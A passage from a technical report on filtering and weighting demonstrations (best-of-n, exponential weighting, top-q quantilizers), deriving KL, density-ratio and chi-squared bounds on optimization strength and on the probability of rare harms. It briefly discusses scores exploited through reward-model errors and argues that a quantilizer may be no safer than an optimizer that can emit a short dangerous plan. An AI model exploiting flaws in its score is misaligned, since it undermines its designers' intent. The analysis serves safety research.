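The result is a loose bound on the KL divergence. As β approaches zero, it becomes log n, which for n = 10 is 2.30 nats, compared with the 1.40 derived above. Aminian and colleagues acknowledge that earlier bounds for ordinary best-of-n are tighter. The bound also depends only on n, the temperature and the range of the scores, not on how often demonstrators score highly.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives two better limits. The first is that soft best-of-n never moves further from p than exponential weighting does at the same temperature. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.5, exponential weighting has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, so soft best-of-n has at most that much for any n. The bound from Aminian and colleagues is 1.51 nats for n = 10.

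The second limit comes from the selection probabilities themselves. For each batch of candidates, calculate

D = Σ λ_i · log(n · λ_i)

This is zero if all candidates have the same chance of winning and log n if one is certain to win. For the four candidates above, it is 0.29 nats. Averaged over many batches, D is an upper bound on the KL divergence, and it exceeds the divergence of exponential weighting by less than log 2. A numerical search by Phan and colleagues suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats. In their simulations, averaging over 16 batches was enough to give a reliable upper bound, and averaging over 64 gave a value close to the expected value of D.

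Unlike the estimator for ordinary best-of-n, D depends only on the scores, so a designer can calculate it for human demonstrations without knowing p. D also works for pass/fail scores at a temperature near zero. If k of the n attempts pass, each passing attempt has a 1/k chance of being selected and D equals log(n/k), so two successes in ten attempts give log 5, or 1.61 nats. With finely graded scores at the same temperature, one candidate gets all the probability and D equals log n, which is up to a nat too high, so the rank formula is a better choice in that case.

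## What does exponential reward weighting cost, and what does the temperature control?

Exponential weighting, which weights each demonstration by exp(r/β), produces the filtered distribution

π(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the average weight under p, E_p[exp(r/β)]. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio is therefore exp(r/β)/Z, and averaging its logarithm over π gives

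KL(π‖p) = E_π[r]/β − log Z

In the running example, if A, B, C and D score 0, 1, 2 and 3 and β is 1, the weights are 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and Z is 4.70. The new probabilities are 0.09, 0.17, 0.31 and 0.43, so the average score rises from 1 to 2.08. The KL divergence is 2.08 − ln Z, or 0.54 nats (0.77 bits), and D becomes 4.3 times as likely as before.

### The highest score for a given KL divergence

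No other distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher average score. To prove it, let m be any distribution over the same behaviours. Substituting the formula for π into KL(m‖π) and rearranging gives

E_m[r] − β · KL(m‖p) = β · log Z − β · KL(m‖π)

Only the last term on the right-hand side depends on m. It is zero when m equals π and lowers the total otherwise, so π maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from p. If m's KL divergence from p is no larger than π's, its average score cannot be higher, because otherwise its total would exceed π's.

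The temperature β is therefore the minimum gain in average score required for each extra nat of divergence from p. At β = 1, exponential weighting moves away from p until another hundredth of a nat would raise the average score by only a hundredth of a point.

A top-q filter gives the highest score for a given limit on the largest density ratio, which is a different constraint. The example shows how the two rules differ:

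| Rule | Average score | KL in nats | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep the top 60% | 1.67 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 2.08 | 0.54 | 4.3 |
| Keep the top 30% | 2.33 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

Exponential weighting scores much higher than the top-60% filter at almost the same KL divergence, because it puts far more probability on D, the harmful shortcut in the earlier example. It has less than half the KL divergence of the top-30% filter, but makes D more likely than that filter does.

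### Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

In 2007, Peters and Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression, an early use of these weights in robot learning. In each round, the current policy acts, and each action gets a weight of exp(return/β), where the return is the total reward that followed. The next policy is trained to imitate these actions in proportion to their weights. Each round starts from the previous round's policy, so the weights multiply. For a single decision with fixed scores, k rounds at temperature β produce the same distribution as one round at β/k.

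Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, changed the weights and reused old data. Their algorithm starts from a random policy and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and add its actions to a buffer of recent experience.
2. Train a value network V to predict the return from each state in the buffer.
3. Calculate each action's advantage, which is its return minus V for that state.
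4. Train the policy to imitate the actions in the buffer, weighting each by exp(advantage/β).

On a fixed set of demonstrations, the first step is not needed, and the rest is a weighted form of behavioural cloning. Peng and colleagues tested this on a million recorded steps per task from trained simulated robots, and the policies performed about as well as the demonstrator or better.

Subtracting V doesn't change which actions the target distribution favours within a state, because it multiplies every weight in that state by the same factor (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies*). But it changes how much each state counts in training. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 on one task and from 9 to 10 on another, with β = 1. Without V, the second task gets e⁹, or about 8,100, times the weight of the first, and the network learns little about the first task. Peng and colleagues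 found that removing V noticeably hurt performance. On a simulated two-legged walker, their full method reached a return of 5,813, compared with 406 for reward-weighted regression.

Both methods put the return from a single attempt inside the exponential, so luck affects the weights. Suppose one action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 3 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble's average return is lower, at 0.75, but at β = 0.5 its average weight is 102, compared with 7.4 for the safe action. A learner that saw both equally often would therefore choose the gamble 14 times as often as the safe action. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that single returns bias the weights, but found that the method worked in practice. They also used the value network to make the return estimates less noisy.

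Their derivation starts from the constrained problem above, which limits the average KL divergence. There, β is a multiplier that has to be adjusted until the policy meets the limit. For simplicity, they fixed β at 0.05 in every experiment. With β fixed, the designer no longer directly controls the KL divergence, which depends on the scores.

### Why β alone doesn't set the strength

The filtered distribution depends on the scores r and the temperature β only through their ratio r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature. *AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that robot learning tasks differ in length and in how often they give rewards, so the same β can leave the weights nearly uniform on one task and put almost all the weight on a single sample in another.

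What matters is the size of β relative to the spread of the scores. Let t = 1/β, so that a higher t means stronger selection. As t rises, the average score under π rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under π, and log Z rises at a rate equal to their mean. Differentiating the formula for the KL divergence then gives

d KL/dt = t · Var_π(r)

The KL divergence keeps growing as long as the filtered distribution contains a range of scores. How quickly that range shrinks depends on the kind of score.

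**Normally distributed scores.** If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, exponential weighting moves the whole bell curve up by σ²/β without narrowing it. The variance stays at σ², so

KL(π‖p) = σ²/(2β²)

A behaviour that scores z standard deviations above the mean has a density ratio of exp(zσ/β − σ²/(2β²)). The ratio grows without limit as z increases.

| β | KL in nats | Density ratio at 4 standard deviations above the mean | Largest ratio of a top-q filter with the same KL |
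|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.13 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| σ | 0.50 | 33 | 1.6 |
| σ/2 | 2.00 | 403 | 7.4 |
| σ/3 | 4.50 | 1,808 | 90 |

Halving β quadruples the KL divergence, and so does a second round of reward-weighted regression. Ten rounds that would each produce a divergence of 0.02 nats alone produce 2 nats together. In a finite dataset, the density ratio cannot exceed its value at the highest recorded score, but a single exceptional recording or scoring error can determine that maximum.

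**Scores within a fixed range.** If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by R, their variance is at most R²/4 under any distribution. Adding up the growth rate from 0 to 1/β then gives

KL(π‖p) ≤ R²/(8β²)

The largest density ratio has a limit too. No weight exceeds exp(r_max/β), and the average weight Z is at least exp(r_min/β), so no behaviour becomes more than exp(R/β) times likelier. With β = R/2, the KL divergence is at most 0.5 nats and the largest ratio at most 7.4. With β = R/4, the limits are 2 nats and 55. (For β below R/8, the logarithm of the largest ratio, R/β, is the tighter limit on the KL divergence.)

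A designer can calculate these limits before collecting any data. They can be loose, because the largest ratio gets close to exp(R/β) only if nearly all demonstrations have the lowest score. In the running example, R is 3 and β is 1, so the limit is 20, but the largest ratio is actually 4.3.

Suppose demonstrations are scored pass/fail, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and demonstrators succeed at a rate s. Then Z = 1 − s + s · exp(1/β), and each success becomes exp(1/β)/Z times as likely. As β falls toward zero, failures lose their weight and the rule approaches an ordinary pass/fail filter, which has a KL divergence of log(1/s) and a largest density ratio of 1/s. The table gives the KL divergence in nats, with the largest density ratio in brackets.

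| β | s = 50% | s = 10% | s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 (1.5) | 0.07 (2.3) | 0.01 (2.7) |
| 0.5 | 0.33 (1.8) | 0.41 (4.5) | 0.08 (6.9) |
| 0.2 | 0.65 (2.0) | 1.96 (9.4) | 2.09 (60) |
| 0.1 | 0.69 (2.0) | 2.30 (10) | 4.56 (99.6) |

At β = 1, the hardest task has the smallest KL divergence, and at β = 0.1 it has the largest. On the task with a 1 per cent success rate, the divergence jumps from 0.08 nats at β = 0.5 to 2.09 nats at β = 0.2, because the rare successes begin to outweigh the failures once β falls below 1/log((1 − s)/s), where s is the success rate. This threshold is 0.22 for this task and 0.46 for the one with a 10 per cent success rate. Someone who chose β using only the easy tasks could miss the jump.

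### Clipping the weights

Peng and colleagues capped every weight at 20 because occasional huge weights made training unstable. With β at 0.05, an advantage of only 0.15 reaches the cap. If most advantages are far above 0.15 or far below −0.15, good actions all get the same weight and bad ones get almost none, so the rule behaves much like a top-q filter.

A cap of 20 on the weights still allows density ratios above 20, because the density ratio is the clipped weight divided by the average clipped weight, which can be less than 1. Suppose one demonstration in 200 earns a reward of 10 and the rest earn nothing, so that V is 0.05. At β = 0.05, each failure has a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, and each success has the maximum weight of 20. The average is 0.47, so successes become 43 times likelier. The cap still helps, because without it they would become almost 200 times likelier.

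To keep the density ratio at or below c, a designer can rescale the weights before clipping them, choosing the constant k so that min(c, k · exp(r/β)) averages 1 over the demonstrations. The clipped values are then the density ratios, so none exceeds c. Among all distributions that respect the limit, this one has the highest average score minus β times the KL divergence.

### Normalizing the scores

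Tang and colleagues worked with robot demonstrations of mixed quality. They kept a cloned policy frozen and trained a small network to adjust the policy's random input noise, weighting the training loss by exponentiated advantages. Before exponentiating, they rescaled the advantages in each batch to run from 0 to 1. Their temperature is the reciprocal of β, so their setting of 3 corresponds to β = 1/3 here. The largest weight in a batch is therefore at most e³, or about 20, times the smallest. With R = 1, the KL divergence between the weighted and unweighted batch is at most 1.13 nats.

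The actual weights varied much less than this limit allows. In datasets where half the demonstrations were clean and half had added noise, clean actions got about 2.25 times the weight of noisy ones on average, which raises their share of the total weight from 50 to about 69 per cent.

Rescaling makes β comparable across tasks, but it gives every batch the same range of advantages, even when the demonstrations are nearly identical. In such a batch, noise in the value estimates can determine the weights. A single outlier squeezes all the other advantages together. Tang and colleagues note that their limit on the weights doesn't guarantee that the ranking of actions is right.

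They compared normalized and raw advantages at four temperatures on four simulated robot-hand tasks. The success rates below are approximate. The last column gives the calculated maximum density ratio for a normalized batch of 256 samples, which occurs when one sample has the top score and all the others have the bottom score.

| β | Success, normalized | Success, raw | Largest possible ratio, normalized |
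|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 46.5% | 2.7 |
| 1/3 | 61.5% | 48.5% | 19 |
| 1/5 | 60.5% | 45% | 94 |
| 1/10 | 58.5% | 37% | 253 |

Plain cloning succeeded 55.2 per cent of the time, so weighting by raw advantages made the policy worse at every temperature. With normalized advantages, the success rate varied by only 3 points while the largest possible ratio rose almost a hundredfold. Each figure comes from 240 test episodes, so a 3-point difference could be chance. The experiment measured only task success, not harm. A designer who looked only at success rates would have little reason to choose β = 1 over β = 1/5, but a rare behaviour's maximum possible likelihood is 35 times as high at β = 1/5 as at β = 1.

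Tang and colleagues also tried keeping only the top half of the demonstrations and weighting them equally, which at most doubles the probability of any demonstration. The resulting policy succeeded 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent for exponential weighting and 55.9 per cent for equal weights on all the data. Keeping the top half therefore gave most of the improvement from exponential weighting, with a maximum probability ratio of only 2.

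Another common method is to standardize the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* when training a language model to ask users for missing information. At each point in a dialogue, they standardize the rewards of several candidate questions and then apply exponential weights. Standardizing sets σ to 1, so if the scores are roughly normal, the KL divergence is about 1/(2β²) whatever the units of the reward.

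The normal formula is inaccurate for pass/fail scores. After standardizing, a success and a failure differ by 1/√(s(1 − s)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent and 10 at a success rate of 1 per cent. At β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.33 nats on the easier task and 4.56 nats on the harder one, but the formula gives 0.5 for both. Standardizing therefore makes selection stronger on tasks where successes are rarer.

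### Tuning the temperature to a KL target

A designer can also set a target KL divergence and let the software find β. *GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this in reinforcement learning, where the scale of the estimated values drifts during training. In each state, it draws 64 actions from the current policy, calculates their weights and measures the KL divergence between those weights and equal ones. This divergence is D, the upper bound given earlier for soft best-of-n. *GeMPO* raises the temperature if the divergence is above the target and lowers it if the divergence is below. The targets ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 nats, and the best value depended on the task.

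With a KL target, the weighting no longer depends on the scale of the scores, but the target does not determine the largest density ratio. With 64 samples and a target of 2 nats, the largest ratio is about 7.4 if a few samples share the weight equally, and 41 if one sample takes as much weight as the target allows. Each round also measures KL from the latest policy, so the target doesn't limit how far the policy eventually moves from the original one.

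### Weights proportional to the reward

Ma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both object that exponential weights can concentrate on a few samples. Wang and colleagues add that this magnifies errors in the estimated values. A simple alternative for rewards that are never negative is to weight each demonstration by the reward itself:

π(x) = p(x) · r(x) / E_p[r]

The largest density ratio is then the maximum reward divided by the mean reward. In the running example the mean is 1, so the ratios for A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The average score is 2.00 and the KL divergence is 0.61 nats. Exponential weighting at β = 1 gave a slightly higher average score (2.08) and a slightly lower KL divergence (0.54 nats), but it made D 4.3 times as likely, rather than 3 times. For pass/fail rewards, proportional weighting is the same as keeping only the successes.

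Proportional weights don't change if every reward doubles, but do if every reward rises by the same amount. Adding 10 to each score in the example cuts D's ratio from 3 to 1.2. Exponential weights change when every reward doubles, but not when every reward rises by the same amount. Wang and colleagues subtract the average value first and give zero weight to anything below it, which makes selection stronger. In the example, only C and D would keep any weight, and D would become 5 times likelier.

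Ma and colleagues show that linear weights like these are optimal when the designer penalizes the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. In their tests on six simulated locomotion tasks, linear weights scored 113 and exponential weights scored 117, on a scale where a standard reinforcement learning method scores 100.

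## Does the same KL mean the same amount of optimization?

As Beirami and colleagues describe, researchers usually compare selection methods by plotting each method's average score, or its win rate against the original model, as a function of KL divergence. This comparison is fair only if a nat of KL divergence represents the same amount of optimization for every method.

To test that, we can assume scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and set each of the three rules to a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. The top-q filter then keeps 10 per cent of demonstrations, best-of-n chooses from about 26 candidates, and exponential weighting uses a temperature of 0.47σ. The middle columns give the density ratio for behaviours scoring one, two and four standard deviations above the mean.

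| Rule | Gain in average score | Ratio at 1σ | Ratio at 2σ | Ratio at 4σ | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% | 1.75σ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best of 26 | 1.98σ | 0.35 | 14.6 | 26 | 26 |
| Exponential, β = 0.47σ | 2.15σ | 0.86 | 7.3 | 534 | no limit |

Exponential weighting gains the most, as proved earlier. It does so by relying heavily on extreme scores. Before filtering, 0.13 per cent of behaviours score more than three standard deviations above the mean. The top-10% filter raises that share to 1.3 per cent, best-of-26 to 3.5 per cent and exponential weighting to 20 per cent.

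The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so large ratios on rare behaviours add little to it. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour 1,000 times likelier adds only about 0.006 nats. A rule that maximises the average score for a given KL divergence will therefore use large ratios wherever the score has a long upper tail.

With a pass/fail score, rules that favour successes and have the same KL divergence produce exactly the same filtered distribution. This is because each rule can only move probability from failures to successes, keeping the proportions within each group.

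### Three rules in one family

In all three rules, a behaviour's weight depends only on its score and never falls as the score rises. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this property to put best-of-n and the usual targets of reinforcement learning in one family. Every member of that family can also be written as exponential weighting of some transformed score.

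For best-of-n, the transformed score is the logarithm of the quantile. The density ratio derived earlier was n · u^(n−1), where u is the behaviour's quantile, and we can rewrite it as

w(u) = n · exp( (n − 1) · log u )

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is exponential weighting with log u as the score and 1/(n − 1) as the temperature. For a top-q filter, the transformed score is zero above the threshold and minus infinity below it, so the exponentials are 1 and 0 at any temperature.

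The optimality proof for exponential weighting therefore applies to all three rules, each with its own score. For a given KL divergence, best-of-n achieves the highest average log-quantile. For a top-q filter, the proof gives the same result as the earlier one for pass/fail filters, that no distribution closer to p always clears the threshold.

The log-quantile gives more credit for avoiding bad behaviours than for finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds 0.69 to it, as much as moving from the median to the top. It also depends only on the scores' ranking, not their size. If an error turns a score of 3 into 1,000, exponential weighting at β = 1 gives that behaviour almost all the weight, while best-of-10 makes it at most 10 times as likely. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two features make best-of-n harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning.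 Using only the ranking limits the effect of a huge error, but a small error is enough to put a bad behaviour at the top.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) treats best-of-n as approximately exponential weighting of the raw score. Under assumptions the paper calls strong, the matching temperature is roughly σ/√(2 log n), with a correction that matters for small n. For n = 26, the corrected formula gives a temperature of about 0.55σ, which corresponds to a gain of 1.83σ and a KL divergence of 1.67 nats. The true figures for best-of-26 with normal scores are 1.98σ and 2.30 nats. The spread is further off, because exponential weighting keeps the original standard deviation while best-of-26 roughly halves it.

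Rules with equal KL divergences when applied once have different divergences when repeated. Suppose a designer applies each rule in the table twice, training a new policy in between and keeping n, q or β fixed. The top-10% filter becomes a top-1% filter, with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Sessa and colleagues note that taking the best of n from a distribution that is already best-of-n gives best-of-n², so best-of-26 becomes best-of-676, at 5.5 nats. Exponential weighting reaches 9.2 nats.

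### A ceiling on the gain

The gain in average score has a ceiling for any rule at all, provided the scores under p have light tails. The exact condition is that for some σ, and for every temperature β,

E_p[ exp((r − μ)/β) ] ≤ exp( σ²/(2β²) )

where μ is the average score under p. Statisticians call such scores sub-Gaussian, because their upper tail is no heavier than a normal distribution's. The earlier optimality argument showed that, for any filtered distribution, the average score minus β times the KL divergence is at most β · log Z. Combining this with the condition gives

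gain ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every β, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is σ/√(2KL). The result is

gain ≤ σ · √(2KL)

At a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, the maximum gain is 2.15σ. Exponential weighting of normal scores reaches exactly this maximum, while best-of-26 reaches 92 per cent of it and the top-10% filter 82 per cent. A rule already at the maximum needs at least four times the KL divergence to double its gain.

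Mroueh proves this bound in the paper mentioned earlier. A later version, written with Apoorva Nitsure, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Mroueh stresses that no better algorithm can exceed the bound, which depends only on the scores under p. A designer who wants more gain per nat has to change the demonstrations, for example by recruiting people whose performance varies more.

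The σ in the condition can be much larger than the standard deviation. For example, if a pass/fail task has a 1 per cent success rate, keeping only the successes raises that rate by 0.99, at a KL divergence of 4.61 nats. The standard deviation is 0.10, and using it as σ would put the ceiling on the gain at 0.30, so the condition needs a σ of at least 0.33. For scores with a range of R, a σ of R/2 is always large enough, so the gain is at most R · √(KL/2).

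The upper bound on the gain is higher when scores have heavier tails. If scores are sub-gamma, a class that includes the exponential distribution, Mroueh's bound has an extra term c · KL, where c measures how slowly the tail falls off. For exponentially distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, c is 1 and the bound at 2.30 nats is 4.45. At this KL divergence, the top-10% filter gains 2.30, best-of-26 gains 2.85 and exponential weighting gains 3.89. Exponential weighting therefore gains 69 per cent more than the top-10% filter, compared with 22 per cent more for normal scores.

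Mroueh also derives a version of the bound that uses the tails of both the original and filtered distributions. This version can be tighter, but for the three rules in the table it is no lower than σ · √(2KL).

The proof doesn't use the fact that the filter ranked behaviours by r, so the same ceiling limits how far any other quantity's average can move, up or down, if both its tails are light under p. This applies to the true quality that the score is meant to track, but the ceiling doesn't determine whether true quality rises or falls. Mroueh shows that if the score increasingly overestimates quality as the policy moves away from p, the ceiling on the true gain is lower.

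### Ranking the rules by win rate

The average score is a poor measure when only the ranking of scores is meaningful. People who compare two answers show which they prefer but not by how much, so any order-preserving transformation of the scores fits their judgements equally well. Gui and colleagues therefore use the win rate, the probability that a draw from π scores at least as high as a draw from p. For continuous scores, this equals the average quantile that draws from π reach in p's score distribution.

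The rule with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence is exponential weighting of the quantile itself, exp(c · u), where a larger c means stronger selection. This follows from the same optimality result as before, with u in place of r. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1). At 2.30 nats, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Win rate | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting of the quantile | 96.3% | 27 |
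| Best of 26 | 96.3% | 26 |
| Keep the top 10% | 95.0% | 10 |
| Exponential weighting of normal scores | 93.5% | no limit |

Exponential weighting has the highest average score but the lowest win rate. It puts extra probability on extreme behaviours, which adds little to its win rate because a behaviour four standard deviations above the mean hardly wins more often than one three standard deviations above it. It also keeps more mediocre behaviours, with about 13 per cent of its output scoring less than one standard deviation above the mean, compared with 1 per cent for best-of-26.

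Gui and colleagues call best-of-n "essentially optimal" in the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. At n = 2, the best possible rule with the same divergence wins 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for best-of-n. At n = 4 the gap is 0.4 percentage points, and at n = 26 it is less than 0.01.

The choice of metric also matters when methods are compared in terms of samples rather than KL divergence. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers algorithms that can only draw samples from a model and score them with an imperfect reward model. Earlier work had shown that best-of-n is suboptimal for expected reward in this setting. The paper finds that, for win rate, no such algorithm can beat best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor, and that the more sophisticated methods designed for expected reward are suboptimal.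 Best-of-n can still exploit errors in the reward model, and the paper proposes a variant that provably doesn't.

Neither yardstick is right for every task. If the score is money saved or minutes taken, the size of the differences matters and the average score is the natural choice. If the score comes from a model trained on people's preferences, the numbers between ranks may mean little. (Experiments comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning have also found that equal KL divergences don't imply equal amounts of optimization.)

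### What do "bits of optimization" count?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a measure that takes the direction of the change into account. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts with a preference ordering over possible outcomes and asks what fraction of them are at least as good as the one that occurred. The measure is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction. With the demonstration distribution as the baseline,

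bits(x) = −log₂ P_p( score ≥ r(x) )

In the running example, where A, B, C and D score 0, 1, 2 and 3, choosing D counts as 3.32 bits because only 10 per cent of demonstrations score as high. C counts as 1.74 bits, B as 0.74 and A as zero.

To measure a filter, we can take minus the natural logarithm of the fraction of unfiltered demonstrations that score at least as well as a given one, and average this over the filtered distribution. The average is positive even without selection. If scores are continuous, the fraction for a random draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average is exactly one nat (1.44 bits). Subtracting that nat makes the measure zero when there is no selection.

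For a top-q filter, the fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to q. The average of log(1/fraction) is then log(1/q) + 1, and subtracting 1 nat leaves log(1/q), which equals the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. With n = 10 this is 2.93, so the adjusted measure is 1.93 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 1.40 nats. As n grows, the gap approaches 0.58 nats.

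The next table compares rules that all have a KL divergence of 2.30 nats.

| Rule | Yudkowsky's measure, less one nat |
|---|---|
| Keep the worst 10% | −0.95 |
| Keep the top 10% | 2.30 |
| Best of 26 | 2.85 |
| Exponential weighting of normal scores | 3.58 |

Unlike KL divergence, Yudkowsky's measure distinguishes keeping the best tenth from keeping the worst tenth, and it gives more weight to extreme outcomes. The figures for the top-10% filter and best-of-26 match the earlier gains for exponentially distributed scores, because minus the logarithm of the fraction always has that distribution. The earlier maximum of 3.89 is therefore also the highest value any rule with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats can reach on this measure.

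Yudkowsky's measure counts all outcomes at least as good as the actual one, and he presented it as directly usable in Bayesian updating. A commenter on his post objected that the evidence for an optimizer depends on the ratio of the actual outcome's probability with an optimizer to its probability without one. If every plausible optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against optimization. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the filtered distribution, is the KL divergence. KL therefore measures how easily an observer could detect the filter, while Yudkowsky's measure reflects how highly the filter's outcomes rank.

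Another commenter pointed out that the measure ignores the number of trials, and KL divergence ignores it too. At 2.30 nats, the top-10% filter uses 10 demonstrations for each one it keeps, and best-of-26 uses 26. Exponential weighting discards no demonstrations, but its weights are very unequal. The usual rule for effective sample size divides the number of demonstrations by the average squared density ratio. By that rule, 100 demonstrations weighted this way carry about as much information as one equally weighted demonstration. Someone commenting much later distinguished power, which an observer can see in the results, from effort, which depends on how the search works.

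### Variants that use the size of the scores

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes. MacDermott and a co-author (2023) argue in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. They tried replacing the fraction of probability with a fraction of value, which is the share of the baseline's average score, measured up from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. In the running example, D supplies 0.3 of the average score of 1, so choosing D counts as 1.74 bits instead of 3.32.

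They rejected this variant because it depends on the worst outcome, even an impossible one. Adding an outcome with a score of −1,000 and zero probability to the example raises the figure for D to 3.32 bits. The post says this change drives the measure toward zero, but under the definition the opposite happens, because every real outcome becomes about equally far above the worst and the measure approaches Yudkowsky's original. The objection holds either way, since an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the answer.

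MacDermott and a co-author also examined John Wentworth's proposal for connecting utility to description length. It turns a utility function into a probability distribution by exponentiating it, much as exponential weighting does. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe outcomes with a code built for that distribution. But the number of bits saved equals the gain in utility, so doubling every utility doubles the bits.

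A better measure is hard to find because two natural requirements leave little choice. If a measure is an average over outcomes and always ranks filters in the same order as their average score, it can only be the average score in different units.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, suggested giving up the first requirement and counting only the smallest shift from the baseline that would have achieved at least as good an average. Any further shift counts as waste. When shifts are measured by KL divergence in this report's direction, exponential weighting always gives the smallest one. With normally distributed scores, the top-10% filter then counts as 1.54 nats and best-of-26 as 1.96, while exponential weighting still counts as its full 2.30. This measure suits a designer who cares about the average score, but a rule's restraint at the extremes also counts as waste.

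All of these measures depend on the baseline. Several commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that an objective baseline exists, and one thought choosing it was essentially the whole problem. Demonstration filters mostly avoid this difficulty because the recordings are samples from p, but the bits are still counted relative to what the demonstrators can do. Suppose booking a flight takes 20 clicks, each with one right link out of ten. Random clicking would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, so any successful booking represents about 66 bits relative to random clicking. Keeping the fastest tenth of people's successful bookings adds only 3.3 bits relative to all their successful bookings.

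### Bits as the length of a strategy

A quantilizer's bits can also be interpreted as a limit on how long the description of its strategy can be. According to one argument, a q-quantilizer performs about as well, up to a fixed number of extra bits, as a perfect optimizer that can use only strategies described in at most log₂(1/q) bits.

Suppose first that the optimizer has found the best strategy with a description of k bits. If the quantilizer's base distribution favours short descriptions, it gives this strategy a probability of at least 2^−(k+c), where c is a constant. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(k+c) then always picks a strategy at least that good, because this strategy and any better ones together make up the entire top q fraction from which it samples.

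Conversely, the optimizer can imitate the quantilizer. A short program with a fixed random seed can generate a long list of samples from the base distribution. About one in 2^k of them falls in the top 2^−k, so one of these almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2^k entries. Describing its position takes about k bits, and the program adds a constant. For q = 2^−k = 0.001, k is about 10.

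If both halves are true, a quantilizer is no safer than a powerful optimizer with a tight limit on the length of its output. A short description can specify a dangerous plan, especially if it can refer to existing computers and tools.

Only the second half clearly carries over to human demonstrations. Choosing one recording from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. But the first half requires a base distribution that gives every short program a reasonable chance, and people don't choose their actions that way. A ten-line script that exploits a flaw in the score may have a very short description, but filtering cannot select it if no demonstrator would ever produce it.

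## Which numbers bound the probability of a rare harm?

Let H be a harmful event, such as a robot arm knocking over a glass, that has probability ε under the demonstrators. Its probability after filtering is the sum of π over all the harmful behaviours. Since π = w · p, this gives

π(H) = Σ p(x) · w(x) = ε · E_p[w | H]

where the sum runs over the behaviours in H. The last factor is the average density ratio of the harmful demonstrations. Every filtering rule multiplies the probability of harm by exactly this average. The step is known as a change of measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use it to rewrite a policy's expected reward as a weighted average over what a reference policy does.

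If the harm is unrelated to the score, the harmful demonstrations have the same average ratio as demonstrations in general, which is 1. Suppose 2 per cent of demonstrations scratch the table, regardless of speed. Of the fastest 1 per cent, about 2 per cent still scratch it. Selection can also reduce harm. In the running example, suppose 20 per cent of A demonstrations and 10 per cent of D demonstrations break something, and B and C never do. The overall rate is 9 per cent. Keeping only C and D lowers it to 3.3 per cent, because most breakages happened in low-scoring demonstrations.

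Averaging the weights of the harmful behaviours would be enough, but usually nobody can list those behaviours, and a dataset of a few thousand recordings probably contains no example of a one-in-a-million accident. The bounds below therefore cover the worst case, in which the harmful behaviours are the ones whose probability rises most.

### Three numbers, three bounds

The top-10% filter has a largest density ratio of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. Suppose a designer knows only one of these numbers and worries about a harm with an ε of one in a million.

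**The largest density ratio.** An average cannot exceed a maximum, so if M is the largest density ratio,

π(H) ≤ M · ε

With M = 10, the harm has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. This bound extends the quantilizer's guarantee to any filtering rule. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies the same inequality to copyright. It compares a generative model with a "safe" model that never had access to a particular work. If the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two models' output probabilities is at most k bits, the first model produces something close to that work at most 2^k times as often as the safe one.

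**The chi-squared divergence.** This is the variance of the density ratio under p, or E_p[(w − 1)²]. Let h be 1 for a harmful behaviour and 0 for any other. The identity above then makes the increase in harm, π(H) − ε, equal to the covariance of w and h under p. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and h has a variance of ε(1 − ε), so

π(H) − ε ≤ √(χ² · ε(1 − ε)) ≤ √(χ² · ε)

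With χ² = 9 the bound is about 0.3 per cent, which is 3,000 times the base rate.

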